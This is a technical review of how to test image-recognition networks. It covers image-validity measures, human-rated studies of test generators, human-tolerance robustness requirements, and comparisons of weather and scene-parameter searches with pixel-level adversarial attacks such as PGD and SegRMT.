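MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)², and PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE),

where x is the seed and y the distorted image. A higher PSNR means a closer match. Ghobari (2024), in *An Active Learning Approach for Automated Validation of Image-based Test Inputs*, gives 30 decibels as the usual mark of good quality, and warns that the measure doesn't always agree with what people see.

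The formula for structural similarity (SSIM), the measure of brightness, contrast and structure that TESTNAV uses, is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

μ is a mean, σ² is a variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the pictures. The constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on this brightness scale, keep the result stable in dark or flat areas. Programs normally calculate SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures, in small windows and average the results.

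The next example compares two changes to a dark patch with a mean brightness of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The first adds or subtracts 8/255 at every pixel, a common limit for adversarial examples. The second is the fog from the earlier example, with a visibility of 100 m and a car 50 m away. It raises a brightness of 0.20 to 0.67.

| Change | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of ±8/255 | 0.001 | 30.1 dB | 0.955 |
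| Fog | 0.22 | 6.6 dB | 0.26 |

Changing each pixel by at most 8/255 cannot bring PSNR below 30.1 dB. The PSNR for fog assumes that every pixel changes from 0.20 to 0.67, and the SSIM for noise assumes that the noise is unrelated to the picture. A threshold of 30 dB for PSNR or 0.95 for SSIM would accept the artificial noise and reject the fog, although a driver could still make out the car.

This fog fails even the looser 20-decibel limit that DiverGet and the segmentation tests use. If the whole picture were as dark and distant as the car, the only fog to pass would have a visibility between about 820 m and 1,000 m, above which it no longer counts as fog. A tester who applies this limit to weather will therefore mostly test mild weather.

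Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, measured how well an image's closeness to the original predicts people's judgement of whether it is valid. On altered photographs of power-grid equipment, the correlation was 0.47 for PSNR and 0.54 for SSIM, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. On small CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.03 for PSNR and 0.11 for SSIM. Closeness can catch badly damaged images, but it barely predicted people's judgement on CIFAR-10.

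### Detectors trained to recognise unusual images

A learned detector compares an image with the whole training set instead of a single seed image. The usual design is a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the network under test. It normally reconstructs an image less accurately if the image is unlike anything in the training set, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is invalid.

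The tester has to set the error threshold above which a picture is rejected. DAIV, one such detector, picks the threshold that best separates the training pictures from a second collection outside the task, such as pictures of clothes for a network that reads digits. SelfOracle needs only the training pictures. It fits a curve to the distribution of their errors and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them, such as one in 10,000, would exceed it.

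Neither detector checks the label. A 5 that a search has turned into a perfect 6 looks entirely normal to both.

### What people saw in the failures

Riccio and Tonella compared both detectors with human raters on failures from five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations change the internal numbers of an image generator, and DeepJanus changes the outlines of digits. The seed images were fives from MNIST, fives from SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and pizzas from ImageNet. Each tool produced 100 failures for each kind of digit and 20 for pizza, except that DeepJanus produced none for pizza because it had no way to represent one.

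The 220 raters were crowd workers. Two of them looked at each image and either chose a class or answered that the image didn't belong to the task. The study counts an image as valid if both chose a class, even one other than the seed's, and leaves out images on which they disagreed about validity. In the table, "kept" is the share of valid images that still had the seed's label.

| Generator | MNIST valid | MNIST kept | SVHN valid | SVHN kept | Pizza valid | Pizza kept |
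|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than unrecognisable images. On SVHN, SINVAD made convincing house numbers, but few of them were still fives. Multiplying the share that were convincing by the share that were still fives suggests that only about 8% of SINVAD's reported failures on SVHN were real.

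Some SVHN photographs are hard to read even before distortion, which may explain why only half of DLFuzz's images kept their labels even though its changes are faint. The study reports no ratings of the undistorted seeds, so it can't show whether the original photographs or DLFuzz's changes made the labels unreliable. It also covers only one class per dataset.

The detectors agreed with people on validity 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted most of the images, so by the paper's counts, a rule that accepts everything would have agreed with them about 88% of the time. Of the 95 images that people rejected, DAIV also rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. All 29 were black-and-white house numbers from DeepJanus, and SelfOracle also rejected all 46 images in that group that people could read.

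Both detectors respond more to an unfamiliar appearance than to a loss of meaning. MNIST digits have a pure black background, so a slightly grey one was often enough to cause a rejection. ImageNet is so varied that the autoencoder learned to reconstruct almost anything, and both detectors accepted every image in the pizza test, including incoherent patchworks that people rejected. A detector trained on street photographs taken in clear weather would probably reject the fog that a tester wants to add, because fog, like the grey backgrounds, would be missing from its training data.

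### Comparisons of test generators

In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DeepHunter, DeepFault, AdvGAN and SINVAD on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. DeepHunter and DeepFault alter seed images to activate chosen neurons, while AdvGAN trains a generator to produce adversarial changes. On ImageNet, SINVAD's images were invalid, and some were plain black. It would still have ranked first by number of failures alone, with failures for 100% of the seeds, compared with 32% to 43% for the other tools.

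The study measured "naturalness" with LPIPS rather than human raters. LPIPS compares the features that another network extracts from the seed and from the new image. It allows for small shifts and textures better than PSNR does, but it still measures closeness to the seed, so an image with heavy fog would score badly however realistic it looked. Mzoughi and colleagues report that tools which found more failures generally made less natural images. Their ImageNet results roughly fit this pattern, but on MNIST, AdvGAN found the most failures (99.1%) and also had the best LPIPS score.

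Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, had 364 people check the images, again with two per image. They compared a variational autoencoder (VAE), a GAN and a diffusion model, searching all three with the same genetic algorithm. The algorithm minimised the margin and kept the latent coordinates within the range seen in training, to avoid unrealistic images. For the larger of two mutation sizes, the table shows how many of the reported failures the raters confirmed as valid images with the original label.

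| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

In total, the raters confirmed 363 of 1,104 failures, or about a third. The diffusion model was best on the more complex pictures and worst on digits. The paper says that it preserved up to 32 times more labels than the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, so 32 is the difference, not the ratio. The diffusion model was also slow, taking one to two seconds per image, compared with about 20 milliseconds or less for the other two models.

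Larger mutations did not consistently make the images less valid. For teddy bears, the share of valid images rose with larger mutations for all three generators. A small mutation therefore does not guarantee a valid image, at least inside a generator, where the size of a mutation is a poor guide to how much the picture changes.

A closeness filter doesn't solve the problem either. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) showed people only images with an SSIM of at least 0.95 and a small pixel difference. Depending on the search settings, people accepted only 44–80% of the MNIST images and 52–68% of the CIFAR-10 images, but 88–100% of the Fashion MNIST images, which show clothes. One likely reason for the lower rates is that the filter compares each image with another generated image, and if that image is already an unreadable scribble,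 a close copy will be unreadable too.

These experiments all concern invented or altered objects, so their rates don't apply to a search over fog and blur. Fog won't turn a 5 into a 6, but it can hide the 5. The tester still needs to estimate from a sample how often the distortion hides the object. If people rate 100 randomly chosen failures out of 5,000 and accept 80, the share of valid images among all 5,000 is probably between 72% and 88%.

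### Asking people only about the hard cases

A tester who wants to sort every image, for example before retraining a network on the images, needs a method that takes less work than having two people rate each one. Ghobari and colleagues built a tool for this, HiL-TV, and presented it in the industry track of ICSE (2025), a software engineering conference. Their partner, the South Korean company SmartInside AI, looks for defects in power-grid equipment and wanted to know how well its neural network would work in Canadian weather. The company used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow, at three strengths each, to 847 photographs.

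Two trained labellers rejected images with missing parts, severe blur, unnatural light or invented objects. Their agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the team dropped the images on which they differed. Company experts then checked whether cracked insulators in the accepted images were still cracked and sound ones still sound, which the labellers couldn't judge. Of the 6,493 images that remained, 54.2% were valid. For this task, crowd workers alone would have passed images with the wrong label.

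HiL-TV calculates 13 measures for each pair of original and altered images, including PSNR, SSIM and an autoencoder's error. It then works as follows:

1. People label a small part of the collection, and the tool trains a simple classifier on the 13 measures.
2. The classifier labels every remaining pair for which its confidence is above a threshold.
3. People label a random batch of the pairs that are left.
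4. The tool retrains the classifier on everything labelled so far and returns to step 2 until no pairs remain.

On the power-grid images, the tool reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the collection, and 99% when they labelled 43%. On 1,574 distorted CIFAR-10 images, people had to label 48.8% and 82.1% to reach the same accuracies. These figures count every human label as correct. At 96% overall accuracy, the classifier was right on about 95% of the power-grid images it labelled itself, and on about 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. Accepting every CIFAR-10 image as valid would have been 80.7% accurate.

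The figures also come from the best of 720 settings that the team tried on each collection, and a new user wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. In a separate comparison with fixed settings and equal numbers of human labels, HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy and beat two validators that each rely on a single measure. Its lead is probably partly due to people having already removed many hard images from its share of the test. For a company that has to sort the whole collection, though, the method is meant to remove those images.

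On the power-grid images, the most useful single measure compared features from a trained network, and its correlation with the human labels was 0.78. On CIFAR-10, its correlation was 0.01. A tester therefore needs some new human labels before trusting a measure or threshold from another project.

### Requirements based on human tolerance

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human judgement to set the limit of the test instead of checking each image afterwards. Their rule is that a distortion which doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect the network's either. They measure the size of a distortion by

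Δv = 1 − VIF,

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives. A Δv of 0 means no visible damage and 1 means that nothing is left. This is more useful than the setting of a filter, because the same brightening can ruin a bright picture and improve a dark one.

To find the limit, about 2,000 people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and said whether each one showed a car. Hu and colleagues sorted the distorted pictures by Δv and found the level at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost on ImageNet pictures, that level was Δv = 0.84. The network must be at least as accurate on pictures with frost up to that level as on clean ones. A second requirement is a metamorphic relation between the network's answers before and after the distortion.

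The limits depend heavily on the pictures. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the limit for frost was 0.61. VIF works for noise, blur and loss of contrast, which cover much of what fog does, but not for rotation or the upside-down image inside a raindrop.

The 0.84 limit reflects people's average performance on randomly distorted pictures, so some pictures below it may still be unreadable. Random testing will rarely produce these pictures, but a search that rewards errors will tend to find them, so people still have to check a sample of its results.

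None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but statistical uncertainty can explain some of these failures. ResNet50, for example, was right on 99.53% of clean pictures and 99.08% of noisy ones. Given the reported uncertainty of 0.61 points, it could have passed only by scoring about one point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which would have put its score above 100%. Other gaps were too large for uncertainty to explain. One CIFAR-10 network fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

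In a larger follow-up, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, compared networks with 7,718 people on 14 distortions and 16 classes of object. They plotted accuracy against Δv from 0 to 1 for both and calculated two scores:

human-relative score = 1 − (average human lead) / (average human accuracy),

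superiority score = (average network lead) / (average network accuracy).

A side's lead counts as zero wherever the other side is ahead. Suppose people average 80% over the whole range and a network 70%, with an average human lead of 12 points and an average network lead of 2. The network's two scores are then 1 − 12/80 = 0.85 and 2/70 ≈ 0.03. None of the networks, which date from 2024 or earlier, matched people over the full range, though a few did slightly better than people at some levels of distortion.

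Human vision may be too low a standard for some systems. Carmakers fit automatic emergency braking partly because drivers overlook pedestrians in the dark, and a network that overlooks the same pedestrians would satisfy Hu and colleagues' rule. Testing such a system requires labels that don't depend on what a rater can see, for example from a simulator or from a clear photograph of the same scene. Shen and colleagues' superiority score can show where a network does better than people, but not how much better a braking system has to do.

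Human performance is too high a standard for other systems. A program that sorts holiday photographs can fail on images with heavy frost without hurting anyone, and a warehouse robot that stops when its camera gets dirty doesn't need to recognize objects through the dirt. Hu and colleagues concede that human performance may seem too hard for networks to match, but they still consider it the fair comparison. Their 200-millisecond limit on viewing time also makes the standard easier to meet than if they compared networks with a driver who watches the road for several seconds.

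Human tolerance is a sensible default limit for deciding which images a classifier should get right, and engineers who know how the classifier will be used can raise or lower that limit. Images beyond the limit still matter for safety. If fog is too thick for anyone to see a stop sign, the sign is still there, and the tester can check whether the network reports low confidence and the car slows down.

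## How the failures compare with adversarial examples

Papers on search-based testing often use *gradient attacks* as a baseline. Like a search over fog and blur, a gradient attack starts from a seed image, but it changes the pixels directly and looks for the most harmful change within a size limit. Because the two approaches differ in several ways, a difference in their results can have more than one explanation.

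### A gradient attack, step by step

Engineers train networks with *backpropagation*, a procedure that calculates how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The same procedure can calculate how much the loss would change with each pixel value of the input. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient, and an attacker can use it to decide which pixel values to raise and which to lower.

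*Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, repeats this calculation many times:

1. Start from the seed image, often with a little random noise added.
2. Run the network and calculate the loss for the correct label.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
4. Raise each value by a small step α if its gradient is positive, and lower it by α if its gradient is negative.
5. If a value is now more than ε away from its value in the seed image, move it back to that limit. This is the *projection*.
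6. Return to step 2 until the network makes an error or the steps run out.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 120, with ε = 8 and α = 3. If its gradient stays positive, the brightness rises to 123, then 126, then 128 instead of 129, because ε limits the total change to 8. If the gradient then turns negative, the brightness falls to 125. The *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, is a simpler attack that takes a single step of size ε.

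The attack works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a colour picture has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and that raising any one of them by the full range would shift the network's margin by 0.0001, up for some values and down for others. If every value moves by 8/255 in the harmful direction, the margin falls by 150,528 × 0.0001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.47. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the margin by about 0.001. Real networks don't respond this regularly, so PGD calculates a new gradient at each step.

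PGD takes little compute. Calculating a gradient takes roughly as long as two or three queries to the network, so 40 steps take about as long as 100 queries. But the attacker needs access to the network's weights.

### How to search, and where

Comparisons often mix two separate choices. A tester can search with gradients or with a metaheuristic, and can search among pixel values or among physical parameters. All four combinations exist:

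| | Pixel values | Physical parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradients** | PGD, FGSM | FogFool, which shapes simulated fog |
| **Metaheuristic** | One-pixel attack, GenAttack | Genetic algorithm over visibility and blur, CMA-Search |

Many attacks on pixels use evolutionary algorithms. The one-pixel attack, for example, uses *differential evolution*, which makes a new candidate by adding the difference between two members of the population to a third. Each candidate specifies the position and colour of one pixel. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024) report in *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* that the attack often succeeded on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it worked mainly on images the network had originally classified with low confidence. An ImageNet picture usually has 50,176 pixels, compared with 1,024 in CIFAR-10, so a single pixel matters much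 less.

Bartlett and colleagues let the search change more pixels. Their tool minimises both the gap between the network's two highest probabilities and the number of changed pixels. They tested five algorithms on 150 ImageNet pictures and five classifiers. The version based on NSGA-II consistently needed the fewest changes, while a version that minimised only the probability gap was the fastest.

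Other attacks evolve noise for the whole picture. *GenAttack* does this with a population of noise patterns, using only the network's output probabilities. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists it with several successors, including SparseEvo, which needs only the top predicted label.

Such attacks succeed far more often when larger changes are permitted. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran several metaheuristics on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a population of 500 and up to 500 generations. With a limit of 0.01 per value, about 2.5 on the 0–255 brightness scale, the attacks almost always failed. Differential evolution succeeded in 2.6% of cases, always at the first step, so random noise was enough for those pictures. With a limit of 0.1, most methods fooled the network on most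 pictures.

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) presents an attack that uses only the network's final decision. The paper reports a 100% success rate and, on average, smaller changes to the images than the well-known attacks it was compared with. The attack uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that the CMA-Search tool described below also uses.

All of these attacks add specks or noise to a seed image. Using a genetic algorithm doesn't make the tests realistic if its candidates are lists of pixel values. Nguyen and colleagues showed this in 2015, when they evolved images that looked like static.

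Gradients can also guide a search for weather effects. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents FogFool, which adds fog to satellite and aerial pictures. It starts with six layers of *Perlin noise*, a smooth random pattern that computer artists use for clouds. Each layer has detail twice as fine as the one before and half the strength. FogFool smooths the combined pattern, blends it with white and with the photograph, and then adjusts it step by step along the gradient. In 97.67% of cases on one dataset and 99.93% on another, the network chose the specific wrong class that the attack targeted.

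FogFool's patterns look like fog but don't follow the fog equation, in which thinner fog lets more of the scene through. FogFool keeps the same share of the photograph at every pixel and varies only the brightness of the fog, so a gap in the fog is darker but no clearer. Zhuang and colleagues mention an earlier attack that searched for cloud patterns with differential evolution, so both kinds of search can explore this sort of image.

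It isn't clear whether gradient-based or gradient-free search works better on physical parameters. Gradient-based search needs a differentiable simulator, and even then the loss may jump, for example when a slight camera movement makes a lamp post hide a distant pedestrian. *Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling Descent* (2023) therefore alternates between evolutionary sampling and gradient steps. In a student project at Carnegie Mellon University on networks that estimate depth, gradient-based search was faster than CMA-ES and random sampling, and the camera positions it found were worse for the networks. The CMA-Search experiments, which used different scenes, had the opposite result.

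### A genetic algorithm that switches goals

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, also search among pixel values, but they try to make the results relevant and hard to notice. They first choose seed images using two scores. The first measures how typical a picture is, based on how many others lie close to it in the latent space of a variational autoencoder. The second estimates how easily the network will fail near the picture, for instance from the size of the network's gradient. The program multiplies the two scores and picks the pictures with the highest products.

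The genetic algorithm then adds random noise of up to r to each pixel value. The limit r is half the smallest distance between two pictures with different labels in the dataset, so a change of this size is unlikely to turn one class into another. The search uses two fitness functions:

F₁ = J, and F₂ = J + αQ.

J is the margin with its sign reversed, so a positive value means an error. Q measures how similar the picture is to its seed, using mean squared error, PSNR or SSIM, and α is a weight. The program selects parents by F₁ while most candidates still get the correct label. It switches to F₂ once most candidates cause errors, and back to F₁ if errors become a minority again.

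Suppose one candidate has J = 0.30 and Q = 0.5, another has J = 0.10 and Q = 0.9, and α is 1. The first step ranks the first candidate higher because its error is stronger. The second step ranks the second candidate higher because its cleaner picture gives it a total of 1.00, against 0.80 for the first. If the search used F₂ from the start, it might settle on clean pictures that never fool the network. Huang and colleagues decided against NSGA-II because it would use many queries on such pictures.

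The method falls between a plain pixel attack and a physical search. It selects for typical seeds and faint noise, but it does not model a lens, a sensor or the air. Fog would exceed the limit r almost everywhere in the picture, and the quality scores measure closeness rather than realism. The method works well for finding inconspicuous adversarial examples but is poorly suited to testing how a network performs in bad weather.

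### SegRMT against gradient attacks

In their 2025 segmentation study, Mzoughi and colleagues made a direct comparison with gradient attacks. Their tool, SegRMT, combines six kinds of distortion. Four resemble DiverGet's: salt-and-pepper noise, Gaussian noise, blank rows or columns (one, or several at regular intervals), and *region dropout*, which sets random pixels in an area to the picture's darkest or brightest value. The other two affect colour, one by replacing all the red, green or blue values with a constant and the other by adding random errors to only one colour.

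A candidate is a list of distortions of any length. Each entry has an on/off switch, the strength of the distortion and the pixels or colours it affects. Crossover cuts the lists only between complete entries. Mutation can add, remove or replace a distortion, or adjust its settings. The population has 50 members, and the search stops after 100 generations, or earlier if the fitness improves by less than 0.1% for 15 generations in a row. The fitness is

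F = (1 − IoU) × PSNR/20 if PSNR is at least 20 decibels, and 0 otherwise,

where IoU is the intersection over union. A picture with an IoU of 0.06 and a PSNR of 24 decibels scores 0.94 × 1.2 = 1.13. One with an IoU of 0 and a PSNR of 20 scores only 1.00, so the search accepts slightly less damage for a closer picture. As printed, the formula would also give an unchanged picture infinite fitness, because its PSNR is infinite and the network's IoU on it is usually below 1. The program presumably excludes this case.

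The tests used the network DeepLabV3 and street scenes from Cityscapes. The baselines were FGSM, PGD (with 10, 40 and 100 steps) and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W). The table gives the mean IoU over all classes.

| Method | Mean IoU | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 79.4% | – |
| C&W | 21.7% | 21.3 dB |
| FGSM | 11.3% | 20.6 dB |
| PGD, 10 steps | 9.4% | 21.8 dB |
| PGD, 100 steps | 9.1% | 21.8 dB |
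| PGD, 40 steps | 8.5% | 21.8 dB |
| SegRMT | **6.4%** | **24.0 dB** |

SegRMT reduced the network's performance the most and stayed closest to the seed images. Mzoughi and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, and statistical tests on individual images make it unlikely that the results were due to chance. It is less clear whether the comparison was fair.

All the methods had to keep PSNR above 20 decibels, but FGSM and PGD, unlike SegRMT, also could not change any pixel value by more than 0.09. At 24 decibels, SegRMT could turn about 0.8% of the pixels from dark grey (0.3) to white, a change nearly eight times larger than PGD could make to any pixel. Thousands of white specks may well disrupt a network more than faint noise with the same total squared error. A gradient attack that limited total squared error instead of the change to each pixel would have been a fairer baseline.

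The settings also put the gradient attacks at a disadvantage. PGD used steps of 0.08 with a limit of 0.09, so one step covered almost the whole distance from the seed value to the limit, leaving little room for fine-tuning. That may be why 100 steps did slightly worse than 40. C&W normally looks for the smallest change that causes an error rather than the most damaging change within a given limit. SegRMT could run the network up to about 5,000 times per picture. The study shows that this network fails badly on specks and stripes, but it doesn't show that a genetic algorithm is a stronger search than PGD, because the two didn't search the same set of pictures. The study also didn't include a random search with SegRMT's own distortions.

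Some of SegRMT's distortions, such as blank rows and random noise, have the same physical basis as DiverGet's. Mzoughi and colleagues describe region dropout as a model of objects that block the view, such as a vehicle in front of a pedestrian, but it scatters black and white dots, whereas a vehicle covers a connected area. Each candidate also specifies which pixels to change, so the search can choose them somewhat as a pixel attack does, whereas a real camera's faulty pixels are in the same places in every picture. None of the distortions depends on the light, the exposure or the distance to an object, and weather is left to future work. SegRMT therefore belongs somewhere between the two columns of the table of search methods.

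### Retraining across attack types

Mzoughi and colleagues then trained five versions of the network, each on clean pictures plus the results of one method, and tested every version on every set of distorted pictures. The table shows the mean IoU in per cent, with a column for each version and a row for each test set.

| Tested on | Trained on SegRMT | Trained on C&W | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD, 10 steps | Trained on PGD, 40 steps |
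|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | **77.4** | 76.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
| SegRMT | **53.8** | 9.8 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| C&W | 68.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | **73.0** |
| FGSM | 49.5 | 53.0 | **66.0** | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.0 | 48.6 | 66.0 | **68.0** | 66.0 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 46.0 | 51.0 | **68.0** | **68.0** | 66.0 |

Training on SegRMT's images helped against every attack, but training on gradient attacks hardly helped against SegRMT. The two versions trained with PGD scored lower on SegRMT's images than the original network, which scored 6.4%. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of disturbance to expect might reasonably prefer the SegRMT version, because its lowest score is 45%, and no other version's lowest score is above 10%.

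In the paper's own table, the SegRMT version came last on each of the four sets of gradient attacks, which contradicts the paper's statement that this version consistently outperformed the others on all datasets. The FGSM version averaged 56.4% over all five distorted sets and the SegRMT version 52.5%, although this average favours versions trained on gradient attacks because four of the five sets consist of them.

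The team also doesn't report whether it reran the attacks on the retrained networks. If it reused pictures made for the original network, the scores show only that each version can handle those old attacks. A new gradient attack, using the retrained network's own gradients, would probably find other harmful changes. The high scores suggest reuse, since the FGSM and PGD versions lost only about 8 to 15 points to changes of up to 23 brightness steps per pixel. The same doubt applies to SegRMT, since its search could also be rerun on the retrained networks.

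### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

An older experiment did give both kinds of attack similar limits. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) put a renderer in front of the network so they could follow the gradient back through the image to the scene. They tested AlexNet and ResNet-34 on 3D computer models of 55 kinds of object.

The attack could change the light, the material or the direction each point of the surface faces. Each attack ran for at most 120 steps and could change each pixel by at most 18 brightness levels from the original picture. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on 233 pictures that both networks had classified correctly.

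| What the attack changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 99.6% |
| Surface directions | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Light | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| All three scene properties | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Even when the attack could change all three scene properties (surface directions, light and material), its pictures differed from the originals about three times as much as the pixel attack's did. The attack's high success rate also depended on changing the surface directions. These are set separately for each point in the picture, so changing them is almost like changing pixels, and a real object's surface can't change that way. Attacks on light and material, which affect many pixels at once, usually failed.

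In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues used Blender, a renderer with higher image quality through which they couldn't calculate gradients. They estimated each slope by changing a parameter X slightly in both directions:

slope ≈ [L(X + d) − L(X − d)] / 2d.

Estimating the gradient takes two renderings per parameter. The scene had 14 parameters for the light and the object's rotation, position and colour, so a full gradient needed 28 renderings. Out of 102 pictures, the scene attack fooled AlexNet on 14 and ResNet-34 on 6. With the same number of steps, pixel attacks fooled AlexNet on 99 and ResNet-34 on all 102.

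The team also tried to reproduce successful pixel attacks by changing the scene. AlexNet kept the wrong label in only 8 of these reproductions, and in the vast majority of the others it returned to the correct one. The optimiser evidently couldn't find scene changes that correspond to this kind of pixel noise.

Unlike pixel noise, the scene attacks that did succeed could be traced to specific changes in the scene, which made them easier to interpret. The network was especially sensitive to colour in one picture and to rotation in another. In one case, rotation alone had little effect, but adding it to a change of colour reduced the network's confidence in the correct class by a further 26 percentage points.

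These networks are long out of date, and the low success rates don't prove that failures under scene changes are rare. In both experiments, Zeng and colleagues required the new picture to stay close to the old one pixel by pixel, but even a small rotation moves every edge of an object and greatly changes the pixels there. They also expected that a better optimiser would find more failures.

### Failures inside the training distribution

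*In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) challenges the common explanation that networks fail on altered pictures because such pictures were missing from the training data. It uses a tool called CMA-Search, which sets no limit on pixel changes and searches only camera and light settings of the kind the network was trained on.

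An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021), describes the experiments in detail. The team rendered about half a million pictures of objects from 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera, including its position, the point it looks at and its field of view. Each scene has one to four lights, each described by 11 numbers. The team drew these settings at random from fixed ranges, so they knew the exact distribution of the training pictures.

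The search uses CMA-ES, which works with a cloud of candidates instead of crossover:

1. Start at the settings of a picture that the network classifies correctly.
2. Draw new settings from a normal distribution around the current centre.
3. Render them and run the network. Stop if it makes an error.
4. Otherwise, keep the settings with the lowest confidence in the correct class, and move the centre towards them.
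5. Stretch the cloud in the directions that worked, and return to step 2, for at most 15 rounds.

If moving the camera left and tilting it up both lower the confidence, the cloud becomes long and thin in that combined direction, and the next round tries more settings along it. For some of the networks, the table shows how often the search found a failure and how accurate the network was on random pictures from the same distribution.

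| Network | Accuracy on random pictures | Failure found by moving the camera | Failure found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |

For ResNet18, the average change that caused a failure was 1.83% of the range for the camera and 6.52% for the light. Two networks designed to be insensitive to small sideways shifts of the picture did better than ResNet18, but still failed about half the time when the camera moved.

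The results show that a network can fail without added noise and under conditions covered in its training. The accuracy figures make these results less surprising. ResNet18 got a quarter of random pictures wrong, and its errors were spread over the full range of camera positions without a clear pattern, so most correctly classified pictures probably had a failure nearby. The less accurate networks also tended to have more failures close to the pictures they classified correctly. The 2021 paper doesn't compare CMA-Search with random settings at the same distance from the seed, so it's unclear how much the search contributed.

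The pictures were also hard because all the objects had the same plain material, the lights could be any colour, and the camera could be upside down. The 2021 paper doesn't report asking people whether they could recognise the objects. The team also applied the search to ImageNet photographs, using a network that redraws a photograph as if taken from a slightly different position, and found similar failures for ResNet18 and CLIP. Nobody knows the exact distribution of ImageNet photographs, so those failures are only approximately inside it.

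Madan and colleagues also tested retraining, but only on artificial data, where each example was a list of 100 numbers from one of two ranges. After they added 20,000 failures to 100,000 training examples, the search still found a failure near every example it started from. With lists of 20 numbers, networks became robust given enough data, but going from 20 to 100 numbers required almost 100 times as many examples. If the same is true of pictures, adding a few thousand failures to the training set won't remove the rest.

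### When each kind of test is useful

Pixel attacks are the right test when someone may want the network to fail and can alter the image file. For example, a person uploading a forbidden picture to a website can add any noise that gets it past the filter, even noise that no camera would produce. An attacker who can change only the scene in front of the camera has a harder task, because the change must still fool the network after the camera captures it.

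These attacks are also somewhat useful for assessing ordinary reliability. In the earlier daylight example, sensor noise changed a mid-grey pixel by less than 2 brightness steps. If a strong attack with a limit of 8 steps can't fool the network, noise like this almost certainly won't either. But withstanding pixel attacks provides little assurance about weather such as fog, which changed a dark car 50 m away by about 120 steps in the earlier example.

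A search over physical parameters finds failures that engineers can describe and act on. If a detector misses pedestrians when visibility is below 80 m and the exposure is longer than 20 ms, the manufacturer can limit the exposure, lower the car's speed in fog, or collect more training images under those conditions. An adversarial noise pattern gives engineers few options besides training on more noise.

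A physical search misses failures caused by conditions its models leave out, such as fog for CMA-Search or water drops on a windscreen for SegRMT. A gradient attack on pixels misses them too, because these conditions change the pixels by more than the attack allows. If either method finds no failures, that result applies only to the set of images it searched.

Neither method measures how often a network will fail in use. In the CMA-Search experiments, the team knew exactly how often each camera position occurred, so it could measure the failure rate on random pictures. For ResNet18, that rate was 25%. The 71% is the share of correctly classified pictures for which the search found a failure nearby.

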